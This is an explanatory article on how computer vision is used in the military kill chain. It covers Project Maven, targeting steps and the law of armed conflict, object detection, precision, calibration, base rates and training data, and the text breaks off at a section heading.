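# Computer vision in the military kill chain: what the software does and what people decide

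## The steps of a strike and the tasks given to computer vision

Computer vision is software that extracts information from images or video, such as which objects are present and where. Armed forces run it on drone and satellite footage to find vehicles, guns and buildings. They also put it aboard some weapons to steer them in the last part of their flight, and in a few reported cases it has selected the target. The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Computer vision can do only certain jobs in that sequence, and armed forces officially leave the others to people and formal procedures.

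The United States turned to computer vision because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Allen (2017), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that a team working around the clock could exploit only a fraction of one drone's sensor data, and that nobody looked at most of what the sensors collected. Analysts spent much of their time on tedious work, such as counting cars or people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. On 26 April 2017 the deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, created a small team called Project Maven to deal with the backlog. In the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work asked first for algorithms that would detect and classify objects in drone video and raise alerts, for use in the campaign against Islamic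 State. Analysts had the first of these algorithms that December.

In 2017, nobody running Maven presented it as a way of choosing targets. According to Allen, outside experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow, data-rich problem where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would do little damage. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* reported on a conference talk that summer by the project's chief, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor. He said the software would look for 38 classes of object, hoped it would let one analyst do the work of two or three, and said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". Maven has since grown into a system for targeting and managing battles, and *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) placed it at the centre of the US strikes on Iran. The counting aid of 2017 and the targeting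 system of 2026 both begin by picking a vehicle out of an image, but they differ in what happens next.

### Find, fix, track, target, engage, assess

US forces divide the kill chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. The wording comes from General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force chief of staff, who predicted in October 1996 that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the surface of the Earth. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts how the remark became an unofficial Air Force slogan and later gained "engage" and "assess". The six steps are used for dynamic targeting, the military's term for handling unplanned targets. For targets known in advance, staffs use a slower cycle, usually working 72 to 96 hours ahead. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*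 says that the two processes differ in timing but that their steps are the same in substance.

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a canvas-topped truck beside a farm building, some way behind the front. The table shows how the six steps apply to this truck. Its last column draws on the Air Force publication and the US joint targeting manual (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018).

| Step | Software | People | Procedure |
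|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Detects an object in the video and labels it "truck", with a confidence score | Set priorities beforehand; judge whether this truck deserves a closer look | Staff make it a potential target, keep watching, hand it to slower planning or drop it |
| Fix | Narrows the type of truck; helps turn its place in the image into a place on the map | Judge whose truck it is and whether it is a lawful target, using other intelligence too | Positive identification; a location precise enough for an attack |
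| Track | Links detections from frame to frame so that the truck keeps one identity as it moves | Interpret what the driver and anyone nearby are doing | Keep a sensor on the truck; if it disappears, return to "fix" or even "find" |
| Target | Counts the people and vehicles in view | Weigh military value against expected harm to civilians; decide whether to strike and with what | Checks against the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list; damage estimate; approval |
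| Engage | On some weapons, holds the truck in view and steers towards it | Give the order; call off the attack if the scene changes | The order goes to a crew, which must receive and understand it; identification checks continue |
| Assess | Compares images from before and after | Judge whether the strike served its purpose and whom it hurt | First damage estimate, then a fuller assessment; possibly a second strike |

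In the first step, the software outputs only a class, a position in the frame and a confidence score, such as "truck, here, 0.87". (The next section explains how a detector produces this output.) The score need not equal the probability that the object is a truck. The Joint Chiefs reserve the term "emerging target" for a detection that meets enough of the commander's criteria to be worth evaluating. If the commander is looking for air-defence radars, a correct detection of a truck may lead to no further action.

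The "fix" step has to produce positive identification, the judgement, required before an attack, that an object or person is a lawful military target. Italy's reservation to the alliance's targeting doctrine, NATO (2016), also places it in this step for dynamic targeting. The Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification that feed into the judgement: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of platform it is and, where possible, its intent. Computer vision is best suited to identifying the type. Identifying the side is harder, because two armies may use the same model of truck, and a farmer may own one too. The Air Force suggests inferring intent from an object's movement relative to friendly forces, so tracking software can supply some evidence of it. But a truck bringing shells to the front would follow much the same path as one going to fetch the wounded.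 Crews therefore also use electronic emissions and transponders that identify friendly aircraft or vehicles.

Tracking matters because an earlier identification applies only if the object being followed is still the same one. If the truck drives under trees and a truck comes out on the other side, someone has to establish that it is the same truck. Analysts can also follow a track backwards in recorded video. Allen writes that after a roadside bomb went off in Iraq, they could rewind the footage to see who had planted it and where that person had come from.

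"Target", confusingly, is also the name of a single step, the one in which staff decide whether and how to attack. It can take the longest, and very little of it is visual. Staff check that the truck still matters to the commander's aims, that no list forbids striking it and that no friendly unit is in the way. They match a weapon to it, estimate the damage to its surroundings and obtain approval. They must also apply the law of armed conflict, in which three rules bear directly on the attack:

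- **Distinction** requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack when the civilian harm that attackers expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions** oblige attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to avoid or reduce harm to them.

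Images can help a good deal with distinction because they can show a gun barrel or a red cross on a roof. They don't show either of the things that proportionality compares, which are military advantage and civilian harm. The advantage depends on the state of the battle, and the harm depends partly on who is inside a building, which a camera looking down at the roof cannot show. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that some states already use other kinds of software to estimate incidental civilian casualties, and that commanders use these estimates as one source among several. The ICRC also proposes recognition tools that would look for civilians and protective emblems and warn the forces nearby. It holds that a person must make the legal determination, because the law binds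 the people who use a system, not the system itself.

The Joint Chiefs want identification to continue during the engagement, in case something changes that affects the decision. Terminal guidance software, which automatically steers a weapon onto its target in the last part of the flight, is designed only to keep the weapon pointed at whatever it is following, even if that turns out to be a farmer's truck.

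After the strike, comparing images can show a crater or a burnt-out chassis, but not what the truck was carrying, and often not who was in it. According to the Joint Chiefs, staffs do not generally recommend another attack based on this first assessment, though a confirmed miss may be an exception.

*Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, a study by Johnson, Green and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School, sorts 28 functions under the same six headings. Perhaps ten of them look like work for image software, including detecting, classifying, locating, maintaining a track and confirming an impact. Others, such as verifying the rules of engagement and ranking threats, are poorly suited to a camera. Although Johnson and colleagues considered all kinds of AI, they expected that functions carrying more decision risk would often need a person.

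The steps also do not always happen separately or in order. When the aircraft that spots the truck is armed, the Joint Chiefs accept that "find" and "fix" may happen almost at once and that coordination and approval may be much shorter. One aircraft can then carry out the whole chain. The software's share of the work stays about the same, but there is less time for everything in the other two columns of the table.

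### A detection, a target and a decision

The phrase "AI identified a target" may refer to at least three separate things. A detection is a software output that labels part of an image as a truck. An identified target is a truck that people have judged, from the image and whatever else they know, to be a lawful military target. A decision to strike is a commander's choice to attack that truck now, with a particular weapon. Many identified targets never lead to such a decision.

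Detection, identification and the judgment that a strike is lawful can each be wrong while the others are right. The detection is wrong if the "truck" is a haystack under a tarpaulin. The detection may be right but the identification wrong if the truck is carrying vegetables. Both may be right, with the truck full of ammunition, but a family is sheltering next to it and the strike would be unlawful. A model's accuracy at detecting trucks therefore doesn't measure how often an army hits the right ones.

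An invented case by the monitoring group Airwars and the AI Now Institute shows how the three can blur together in practice. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a drone's software picks out trucks arriving at a disused community centre and people loading "large boxes or crates". The software identifies only boxes, but the analyst infers that they contain weapons connected to recent attacks and urgently recommends a strike before the convoy leaves. The software also labels the four figures "military-aged males" from their size and gait. That label is more ambiguous because it sounds like an observation but encourages a conclusion about who is a fighter. Because critics of military AI invented the case, it is not evidence of how often this happens, but it does show where a description can become a judgement.

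### Software in a headquarters and software aboard a weapon

The same detector can be used in a headquarters' decision-support system or aboard a weapon. A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends military decisions but does not itself release a weapon. An officer sees the detector's output on a screen and can compare it with other intelligence, ask for another pass by the drone, or reject it. Aboard a weapon, the output goes to the steering without anyone having to read it, and there may be only seconds in which to object. Armies still have a practical reason to put detectors aboard weapons. The ICRC's *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation* acknowledges that weapons that can find their own targets still work where communications fail.

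Regulation has focused on weapons. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems (a later section discusses the definitions) and excludes systems that are not weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a critique by a US Army lawyer, shows how much this leaves out. At a demonstration in 2020, the Army tested three linked technologies. TITAN gathered and enriched data from many sensors, Prometheus recognised threats in the data and generated coordinates, and FIRESTORM paired the targets with weapons. Together they performed much of the work between "find" and "engage", but the directive does not apply to them because none is a weapon. DiNapoli adds that many such tools also fall outside the formal legal reviews that states conduct for new weapons. The ICRC wants states to review these tools anyway if they affect how forces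 use weapons. That position seems sounder, because a wrong coordinate does the same damage whether it comes from a weapon system or from separate software.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually answer worries about all this by saying that a human remains "in the loop". The most familiar definitions come from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which the organisation wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic, and they concern robotic weapons:

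- With a human **in the loop**, the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command.
- With a human **on the loop**, it can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
- With a human **out of the loop**, it does both without any human input.

South Korea installed the SGR-1 sentry robot for testing along its border with the North in 2010. The robot sensed people by heat and motion but needed a soldier's command to fire, which put a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch also cited an engineering journal's report that it had an automatic mode. The human's role is less clear with the American C-RAM gun, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target but must do so almost instantly. The writer Peter Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quoted, put the time for overriding the machine at half a second and thought few operators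 would be willing to try. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon as fully autonomous when a human is on the loop but the supervision is too limited to matter.

DiNapoli would drop the terms altogether. They don't specify what the person must know or do, so a soldier who presses a button whenever a red light comes on is as much "in the loop" as one who studies the evidence for an hour. Which term applies also depends on which process one means. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The terms are popular with officials but, DiNapoli notes, appear nowhere in Pentagon policy. DiNapoli proposes asking instead whether a person can still understand and shape a system's outcomes. That is a better question, though it leaves open how much understanding is enough.

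In the example of the truck beside the farm building, an officer who reads the file and orders the strike is in the loop by any definition. But if software scanned footage of the whole district and picked out this truck rather than forty others, the officer took no part in that selection and may not know it happened. Human Rights Watch's definitions do not cover this selection, because software that only draws up a list does not deliver force.

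## How software finds a vehicle in a video frame

An object detector draws the box around the canvas-topped truck and produces the "0.87" beside it. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable settings. Developers train a network on images where people have already drawn the correct boxes, and a computer adjusts the settings until the network's boxes come close to theirs. After training, the settings stay fixed, and the detector computes its output from the pixels alone, without using radio intercepts or patrol reports.

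### From a frame to a list of boxes

The software receives a frame as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. It usually shrinks the frame first to a fixed size, often 640 by 640 pixels. The early layers of a neural network pick out simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine them into larger ones such as a wheel or the outline of a cab. For thousands of positions across the image, the final layers calculate a proposed box and a score for every target class on the model's list. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) describes a small network for finding missing people that produces a score every four pixels, or about 20,000 scores for one thermal frame.

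A model normally chooses from a fixed list of classes. If the list is "tank", "truck" and "car", the model cannot output "combine harvester", so it either gives a harvester one of those three labels or draws no box around it.

Detectors produce these boxes in different ways. Those in the YOLO family ("You Only Look Once", first published in 2016) locate and classify objects in a single pass, which makes them fast enough for live video. Faster R-CNN, an older design, first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. DETR uses a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to relate all parts of the scene to one another and output a finished set of boxes.

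Most detectors at first produce several boxes for the same truck, because they predict a separate box from each of several neighbouring positions in the image. These boxes are slightly shifted from one another and might have scores of 0.87, 0.81 and 0.64. The usual remedy, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount. The software measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap.

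Merging can cause miscounts by combining the boxes around two trucks parked close together. Software can also count one truck twice if it processes a large image in separate tiles and a tile border runs through the truck. *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (Becker, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the box around the cut-off piece has an IoU of 0.41 with the box around the whole object. The merging rule requires 0.5, so both boxes remain and the software counts the object twice.

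A threshold then discards every box whose score is too low, and the rest appear on the screen.

In video, a tracker then predicts where each object should be in the next frame, matches the new boxes to those predictions and gives each object a number that it should keep while it stays in view. Low frame rates make this harder because vehicles move further between frames. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) tests tracking under these conditions on 18,421 frames from combat videos posted online. Linking frames also helps to remove false detections that appear only briefly. When Venkat and Anjali added a short memory across frames to their own detector, false alarms fell from 0.20 to 0.11 per frame, though they could not show that it found more people. A tracker is little help against an error that recurs in every frame. If a detector mistakes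 a haystack for a vehicle with a score of 0.8, it will probably give the haystack about the same score in the next hundred frames, so those detections are not independent evidence.

### How many pixels an object needs

All of this depends on how much of the image the object fills. *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026) gives the formula N = f × S / D, where N is the object's length in the image in pixels, S is its real length, D is its distance from the camera, and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. A truck that measures 8 by 2.5 metres from above covers about the same area as a square 4.5 metres on a side. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, that square is 18 pixels across at 500 metres, 9 at one kilometre and 4.5 at two.

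Becker and colleagues measured how often a detector found objects of different sizes in VisDrone, a public collection of drone images from Chinese cities and suburbs. The detector found three quarters of the objects that were 14.3 pixels across, half of those at 8.7 pixels, a quarter at 5.6 pixels and very few that were smaller. If the same rates held for the truck, the detector would usually find it at 500 metres, about half the time at one kilometre and almost never at two.

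These sizes refer to the image that reaches the network, after any shrinking. If software reduces a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640, the 18-pixel truck at 500 metres becomes a 6-pixel truck, which removes most of the advantage of a good camera. Becker and colleagues found that a small model working on images 2,048 pixels wide beat a medium-sized one working at 1,280, with about the same computing power. A longer lens also helps, but it narrows the strip of ground in view.

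Low resolution is only part of the reason detectors miss small objects. In another test, Becker and colleagues blurred large objects to half their resolution, and the share the detector found fell by only about three percentage points. Detection was about nine points worse for objects that were small from the start than for blurred ones of the same apparent size, probably because small objects in real scenes are often partly hidden or crowded together.

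Finding an object also takes fewer pixels than working out what it is. According to the bird study, cameras can still detect and track a target a few pixels across at ranges where they can no longer identify the species. *HEROIC* (2026), a paper on search robots, tested a second model meant to sort real detections from false ones. The model did no better than chance on objects under 20 pixels and became reliable at 30. A Ukrainian drone programmer with the callsign "Jack" says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that reliability drops quickly when the target is only a few pixels in size, which is why drone makers care so much about optics. So for a long stretch of a drone's approach, the software may be able to put a box around an object but have too few pixels to distinguish a tank from a tractor.

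### Precision, recall and the threshold

Two figures describe a detector's errors. Both rest on counts of true positives (TP, boxes with a real truck in them), false positives (FP, boxes without one) and false negatives (FN, trucks without a box):

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the software's detections that are correct.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the real trucks that the software finds.

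Suppose a batch of frames contains ten trucks. With the threshold at 0.8, the detector reports five boxes, all correct, so precision is 100% and recall is 50%. At 0.5, it reports twelve boxes, eight of them correct, so precision falls to 67% and recall rises to 80%. At 0.2, it reports thirty boxes, nine of them correct, for a precision of 30% and a recall of 90%. Changing the threshold doesn't change the network's calculation.

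Venkat and Anjali's results illustrate the trade-off between missed objects and false alarms on real images. They trained a small YOLO model on photographs from mountain search exercises and tested it at 15 places. At one threshold, it found 45% of the people, with 0.87 false alarms per image. A lower threshold raised detection to 53% but nearly doubled false alarms, to 1.68 per image. In video at 30 frames a second, even the higher threshold would produce about 26 false boxes a second, although many would mark the same object, such as a rock, in successive frames.

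*Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) shows that a detector can have high precision and still miss most objects. The study tested detectors that search for whatever a user types in and were trained mainly on pictures taken at ground level. With the prompt "Aerial view of" before each class name, one detector reached 93% precision but missed nearly 98% of the objects. A seller could truthfully advertise it as 93% precise. Another detector found 25% of the objects and produced 2.2 false alarms for every correct detection. These were different models, so the gap between their results is not purely a matter of thresholds.

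Somebody has to choose the cut-off, and the choice depends on which mistake is worse. Tsourveloudis suggests that many false alarms may be acceptable where a person can filter them out, as in a search for survivors. (A later section covers how well people do this.) Aboard a weapon, there may be nobody to filter them. The mistakes caused by a high cut-off are harder to notice, because an officer who receives only the boxes above 0.8 cannot tell from the screen that half the trucks are missing.

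A threshold also doesn't carry over reliably from one place to another. Venkat and Anjali set their thresholds at one location to allow a certain number of false alarms, then kept them unchanged at new locations. There, the same YOLO design produced between 1.7 and 3.4 times as many false alarms as they had aimed for.

### Typical results from the air

Researchers usually summarize the trade-off between precision and recall with one number, average precision (AP). They gradually lower the threshold, record the precision at each level of recall and average the results. An AP of 100% would mean that the detector found every object before it made any false detections, but an AP of 27% does not mean that it finds 27% of the vehicles. A box generally counts as correct if its IoU with the hand-drawn box is at least 0.5. A stricter version of AP averages the scores for ten minimum IoU values, from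 0.5 to 0.95.

On DOTA, a standard set of large aerial images, the best combination Becker and colleagues tried reached an AP of about 72% by the lenient measure. On VisDrone, a harder set, they used the stricter measure, and a small YOLO model scored 23% with images 640 pixels wide and 38% with images 2,048 pixels wide.

Military footage is scarcer. The most useful public test is *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), a joint effort by European research institutes and arms companies. The researchers filmed T-72 tanks, howitzers, armoured carriers, civilian cars and people at sites in France and Norway, partly in snow and partly behind trees, and ran publicly available detectors on the footage. On aerial footage, the best model reached an AP of 27% by the lenient measure. For small objects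 in that footage (under 32 by 32 pixels), no model reached 10% by the harsher measure. For large objects, in aerial and ground footage combined, scores reached 59%.

An army's own system would probably do better than these models, none of which had trained on the military footage. Liezenga and colleagues' main conclusion is that such training remains essential. They also ran every model at 640 by 640 pixels, which the VisDrone results suggest makes detection considerably worse. Some of the errors would matter little to a commander. The hand-drawn box around a tank included the gun barrel, while the software's box stopped at the hull, so the overlap between the two shrank even though the detector had found the tank.

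Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, did train on military images, 1,700 of them, all from drones. Their model reached a precision of 62% to 75% and a recall of 56% to 67%, depending on the version of the images. These figures are likely to flatter it, since the training and test pictures came from the same collection. The "thermal" and "night vision" versions were ordinary photographs that the team had recoloured, so they contained no heat information at all. Still, a recall somewhere around 60% or 70% seems a fair expectation for a small detector on images much like those it trained on. (A figure of 70% has also come out of Ukraine, and a later section examines it.)

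### What "90%" on the screen means

Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, showed Euromaidan Press his software analyzing pictures of Russian combat vehicles. It displayed a percentage above each vehicle, low for distant ones and up to 90% for some nearby ones. Hipp said the model could identify Russian targets with over 80% certainty. He might have meant the average score, precision or recall, which are different measures.

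A score of "90%" means a nine-in-ten chance that the label is right only if the model is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of how detectors cope with new conditions, gives the standard definition of calibration, under which about 80% of predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct. Nothing in a network's design guarantees this. The network's last step converts its output to a number between 0 and 1, which makes it look like a probability. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) tested a network on whether an image contained a vehicle and found it overconfident in both directions, with scores too close to 0 and 1.

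To measure the problem, researchers sort detections into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share that are correct. If 100 detections in a bin have an average score of 0.90 and 75 of them are correct, the gap is 0.15. The expected calibration error is the average gap across all bins, weighted by the number of detections in each. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, calculated it for five detectors they had trained on the same daytime road scenes. In clear weather it was about 0.02 for three YOLO models, 0.20 for Faster R-CNN and 0.44 for DETR. So a score displayed as "90%" could be close to the true rate in one program and far from it in another, with no visible difference on the screen.

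Even YOLO's excellent calibration result needs careful interpretation. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that detectors produce many boxes with scores close to zero. Almost all of these boxes are wrong, as their scores imply, so they lower the average calibration error but reveal little about calibration for the boxes at 0.9 that an operator would act on. A well-calibrated detector can also detect poorly. At night, the YOLO models' calibration error stayed below 0.03 while their average precision fell by more than half.

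Developers can correct the scores afterwards with a formula fitted to test images. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that this brought the scores much closer to the actual chance that a detection is correct. How well the correction works depends on how closely the test images match the place where the software is used. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* warns that in new conditions, scores can become too high or too low, by amounts that vary with the class and size of the object.

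A detector gives a score for each box it draws, but *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that it gives no probability that a region without a box is empty. Correcting the scores does not supply that probability. The screen shows no boxes both when a field is empty and when it holds three trucks that all scored below the threshold.

### The same model at the front and in a town

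Suppose a drone's software examines 10,000 vehicles over a few weeks, of which 100 are military. It finds 70% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones. Because 9,900 of the vehicles are civilian, this produces 198 false detections alongside 70 true ones. Precision, the share of flagged vehicles that are military, is 70 / (70 + 198), or about 26%. Roughly three out of every four vehicles that the software flags as military are civilian.

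Now keep the model exactly as it is and change only the traffic.

| Where the drone is flying | Military vehicles among 10,000 | True detections | False detections | Military vehicles missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A town far from the fighting | 10 | 7 | 200 | 3 | 3% |
| A town with some military traffic | 100 | 70 | 198 | 30 | 26% |
| A supply route | 1,000 | 700 | 180 | 300 | 80% |
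| A front that civilians have mostly left | 9,000 | 6,300 | 20 | 2,700 | 99.7% |

The base rate is the share of vehicles that are military, and its effect is easiest to see in odds. A military vehicle is 35 times as likely as a civilian one to trigger this detector (70% divided by 2%), so a detection multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 35, wherever the drone is. In the town with some military traffic, the odds start at 1 to 99 and end at 35 to 99, which is the 26% in the table. At the front, they start at 9 to 1 and end at 315 to 1, so a detected vehicle is almost certainly military.

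A precision figure therefore means little unless one knows the mix of vehicles it was measured on. A company that tests its product on footage from the front could report 99.7% precision in good faith, while a unit that flies the same product over a town could find that most of its alerts are wrong. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows a related problem using simulated, non-image data. Two detectors seemed equally strict, but one had a false-positive rate of 36% and the other 0.27%. When only 2% of the cases were real, their precision was 5% and 88%, respectively.

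To reach 90% precision in the town with 100 military vehicles, at the same recall, the developers would have to cut the share of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged from 2% to about 0.08%, or eight vehicles in 9,900. Making the model stricter by raising its threshold would reduce false alarms but also lower recall. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same problem in systems that screen whole populations for a handful of suspects. When false flags are expected to far outnumber true ones, a flag on its own is nearly worthless as evidence.

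A change in the base rate also makes the percentage on the screen wrong, even if the trucks look exactly the same. Suppose a developer has calibrated the scores perfectly on footage in which half the vehicles are military. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that a vehicle is military. In the town, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 9 to 99, a chance of about 8%.

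The example leaves out some false detections because it counts only those caused by civilian vehicles, and sheds and haystacks can also set off a detector. It also treats the 2% as fixed, when it would vary from place to place. A town with many canvas-topped delivery trucks would produce more mistakes than one full of small cars. Searches for missing people suggest what can happen in practice when targets are rare. Venkat and Anjali describe how other researchers ran a detector on 18,759 frames from a real search. It had achieved 79% precision and 84% recall on a standard test, but in the search it labelled bushes and rocks as people and produced no useful lead. Rarity cannot fully explain this result, because the detector also missed members of the search team.

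### Why "tank" is an easier class than "combatant"

A tank is identified by its shape. It has a hull, tracks, a turret and a long gun, whatever its crew is doing. People who label training images can therefore agree that a picture shows a tank, and when the detector later puts a box around one, anyone can check the box against the picture. The detection does not establish whose tank it is or whether it is a burnt-out wreck.

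Trucks are more difficult, because an ordinary truck is a military objective only through its use or intended use. The ICRC (2026) argues that the status of such objects depends on "nuanced, context-dependent cues" that fit poorly into a general target profile. In the European test with the T-72s, the researchers merged tanks and family cars into one class, "vehicle", so that they could use civilian models. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge that a human operator would then have to judge the threat.

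People, too, are hard to detect partly because of their size. According to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), the smallest people in VisDrone cover only three pixels. On the modest camera in the *HEROIC* study, a standing person filled the required 30 pixels only within about 14 metres, while a church did so at 122 metres. In Mahin and colleagues' clear-weather road scenes, the best model found 76% of cars but 55% of people. Better cameras and more training data should narrow that gap.

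They will help much less with legal status. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A man in jeans may be a lawful target while he is firing a mortar but may no longer be one an hour later, when he is walking home for good. Soldiers can also lose their status as targets. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, says attackers must spare anyone who is in the enemy's power, is defenceless because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness, or has clearly shown an intention to surrender.

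The image collection that Shuvo and colleagues used has a class called "soldier", alongside "tank" and "radar". A person labelling the pictures can go by uniform, helmet and rifle, so the class means "person who looks like a soldier". The labeller often couldn't tell from a picture whether someone is a combatant in the legal sense. Without correct labels, nobody can count true and false positives, so a claim that software recognises combatants with 90% precision would have no clear meaning. The label "military-aged male" in Airwars' invented strike uses appearance alone in place of legal status.

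*Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) summarises the case of critics of autonomous weapons, who say that machines cannot recognise the subtle cues that separate fighters from civilians, or from soldiers who are surrendering or wounded. This is probably too strong as a claim about what software can ever detect in an image. Raised hands and white flags are visible, so developers could train a detector to find them, much as they train one to find turrets. A human analyst with the same twelve pixels could not tell a fighter from a farmer either. But the analyst can wait, ask for another pass or find out what the person was doing an hour ago, and the detector's score does not include that extra information.

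A person's legal status can also change between the detection and the strike. A soldier who collapses from a wound still has his uniform and rifle, so "soldier" is still a correct detection even though attacking him has become unlawful.

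## Training footage and the errors that appear in the field

A detector can flag only what people have prepared it to flag. Before it is used, they choose the target classes, select the training footage, draw boxes around targets such as trucks, and judge whether the finished model is good enough. If the detector later fails to mark a vehicle, any of those decisions may be the cause.

Ukraine has turned this preparation into a state programme. The team behind DELTA, the country's battlefield management system (described in the next section), created a platform called Avengers Labs. According to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the platform holds 5 million annotated frames, most of them from DELTA, and companies that pass vetting can train their own models on them.

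### Choosing the classes and the footage

The targets the ministry names in the collection are all military: tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry, and aircraft such as Shahed attack drones and reconnaissance drones. The full list is probably longer, and the ministry doesn't explain how its labellers treat tractors, ambulances or family cars. That matters because a network learns what a tank is partly from things that are not tanks. Developers can give tractors their own class, or include many frames of tractors without boxes around them, so that training penalises the network for flagging one. If they do neither, training doesn't penalise the network for labelling a tractor as artillery.

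The list of classes also limits what the software can report about a real tank. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on Project Maven, told The Wire China that Maven's algorithms in Ukraine could not identify tanks with their turrets blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage after a strike. Someone has to decide to distinguish destroyed tanks from intact ones, and find enough pictures of wrecks, before the software can report them.

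Ritters (2026) reports in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* that a portal Ukraine opened to its allies in March 2026 offers more than two million hours of combat drone video, with over five terabytes added every day. By comparison, five million frames played at 30 per second would last about 46 hours, so people have to choose a tiny part of what the drones record.

The selection is more varied than 46 hours suggests. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* reports that the labelled frames come from "tens of thousands" of flights, or between about 50 and 500 frames per flight. But frames from one flight tend to show the same few vehicles in the same light, so the number of distinct scenes is probably closer to the number of flights than to five million.

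The footage is also likely to be lopsided, because crews fly where they expect to find the enemy. UNITED24 describes clips of attacks in which a soldier jumps or a driver swerves to avoid the drone. Such clips are well suited to training software to follow a fleeing truck. They presumably include very few scenes of towns on an ordinary weekday, where examples of harmless trucks would be most useful for training a detector.

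### Drawing the boxes

The Pentagon at first treated labelling training footage as clerical work. Manson says Maven inherited several years of drone video, but it was old, sat in cupboards and would not work with current systems. The team then asked volunteers from the armed services to label new footage. The volunteers were inconsistent and not good enough, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial firms took over, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has run much of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone, and Manson says the labels still have problems.

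Labellers need rules for unclear cases, such as whether the box includes the gun barrel, whether to mark a tank when only its turret shows above a hedge, and whether a burnt-out hull counts. If two labellers decide differently, the network trains on contradictory examples. Omissions do more harm, because when a labeller overlooks a tank under a camouflage net, training penalises the network every time it finds that tank. If the same frame is in the test set, the test counts a correct detection as a false alarm. A common check is to give some frames to two people and compare their boxes, but this cannot reveal a tank that both missed.

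By December 2017, people had labelled about 150,000 images for Maven, and by 2024 its training set had at least four million. Avengers Labs has a similar number, five million frames, but the totals aren't strictly comparable because Maven's images include satellite pictures and warships, while the Ukrainian frames come mostly from drones over one front. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review that discusses Manson's book, says a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images.

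DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, has added labelled drone video from Ukraine, including thermal footage, to the collections it offers to government and commercial customers. Experts told Euromaidan Press that finding, sorting and labelling usable footage can be one of the most expensive and time-consuming parts of development for drone makers in Ukraine.

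Small firms cut costs by training small models on small datasets. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes companies that do this with data from their own missions or social media. Such a model fits on a cheap chip, and its makers can retrain it quickly when conditions change. However, a small dataset covers fewer kinds of weather, ground and vehicle.

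### Testing a model and approving it

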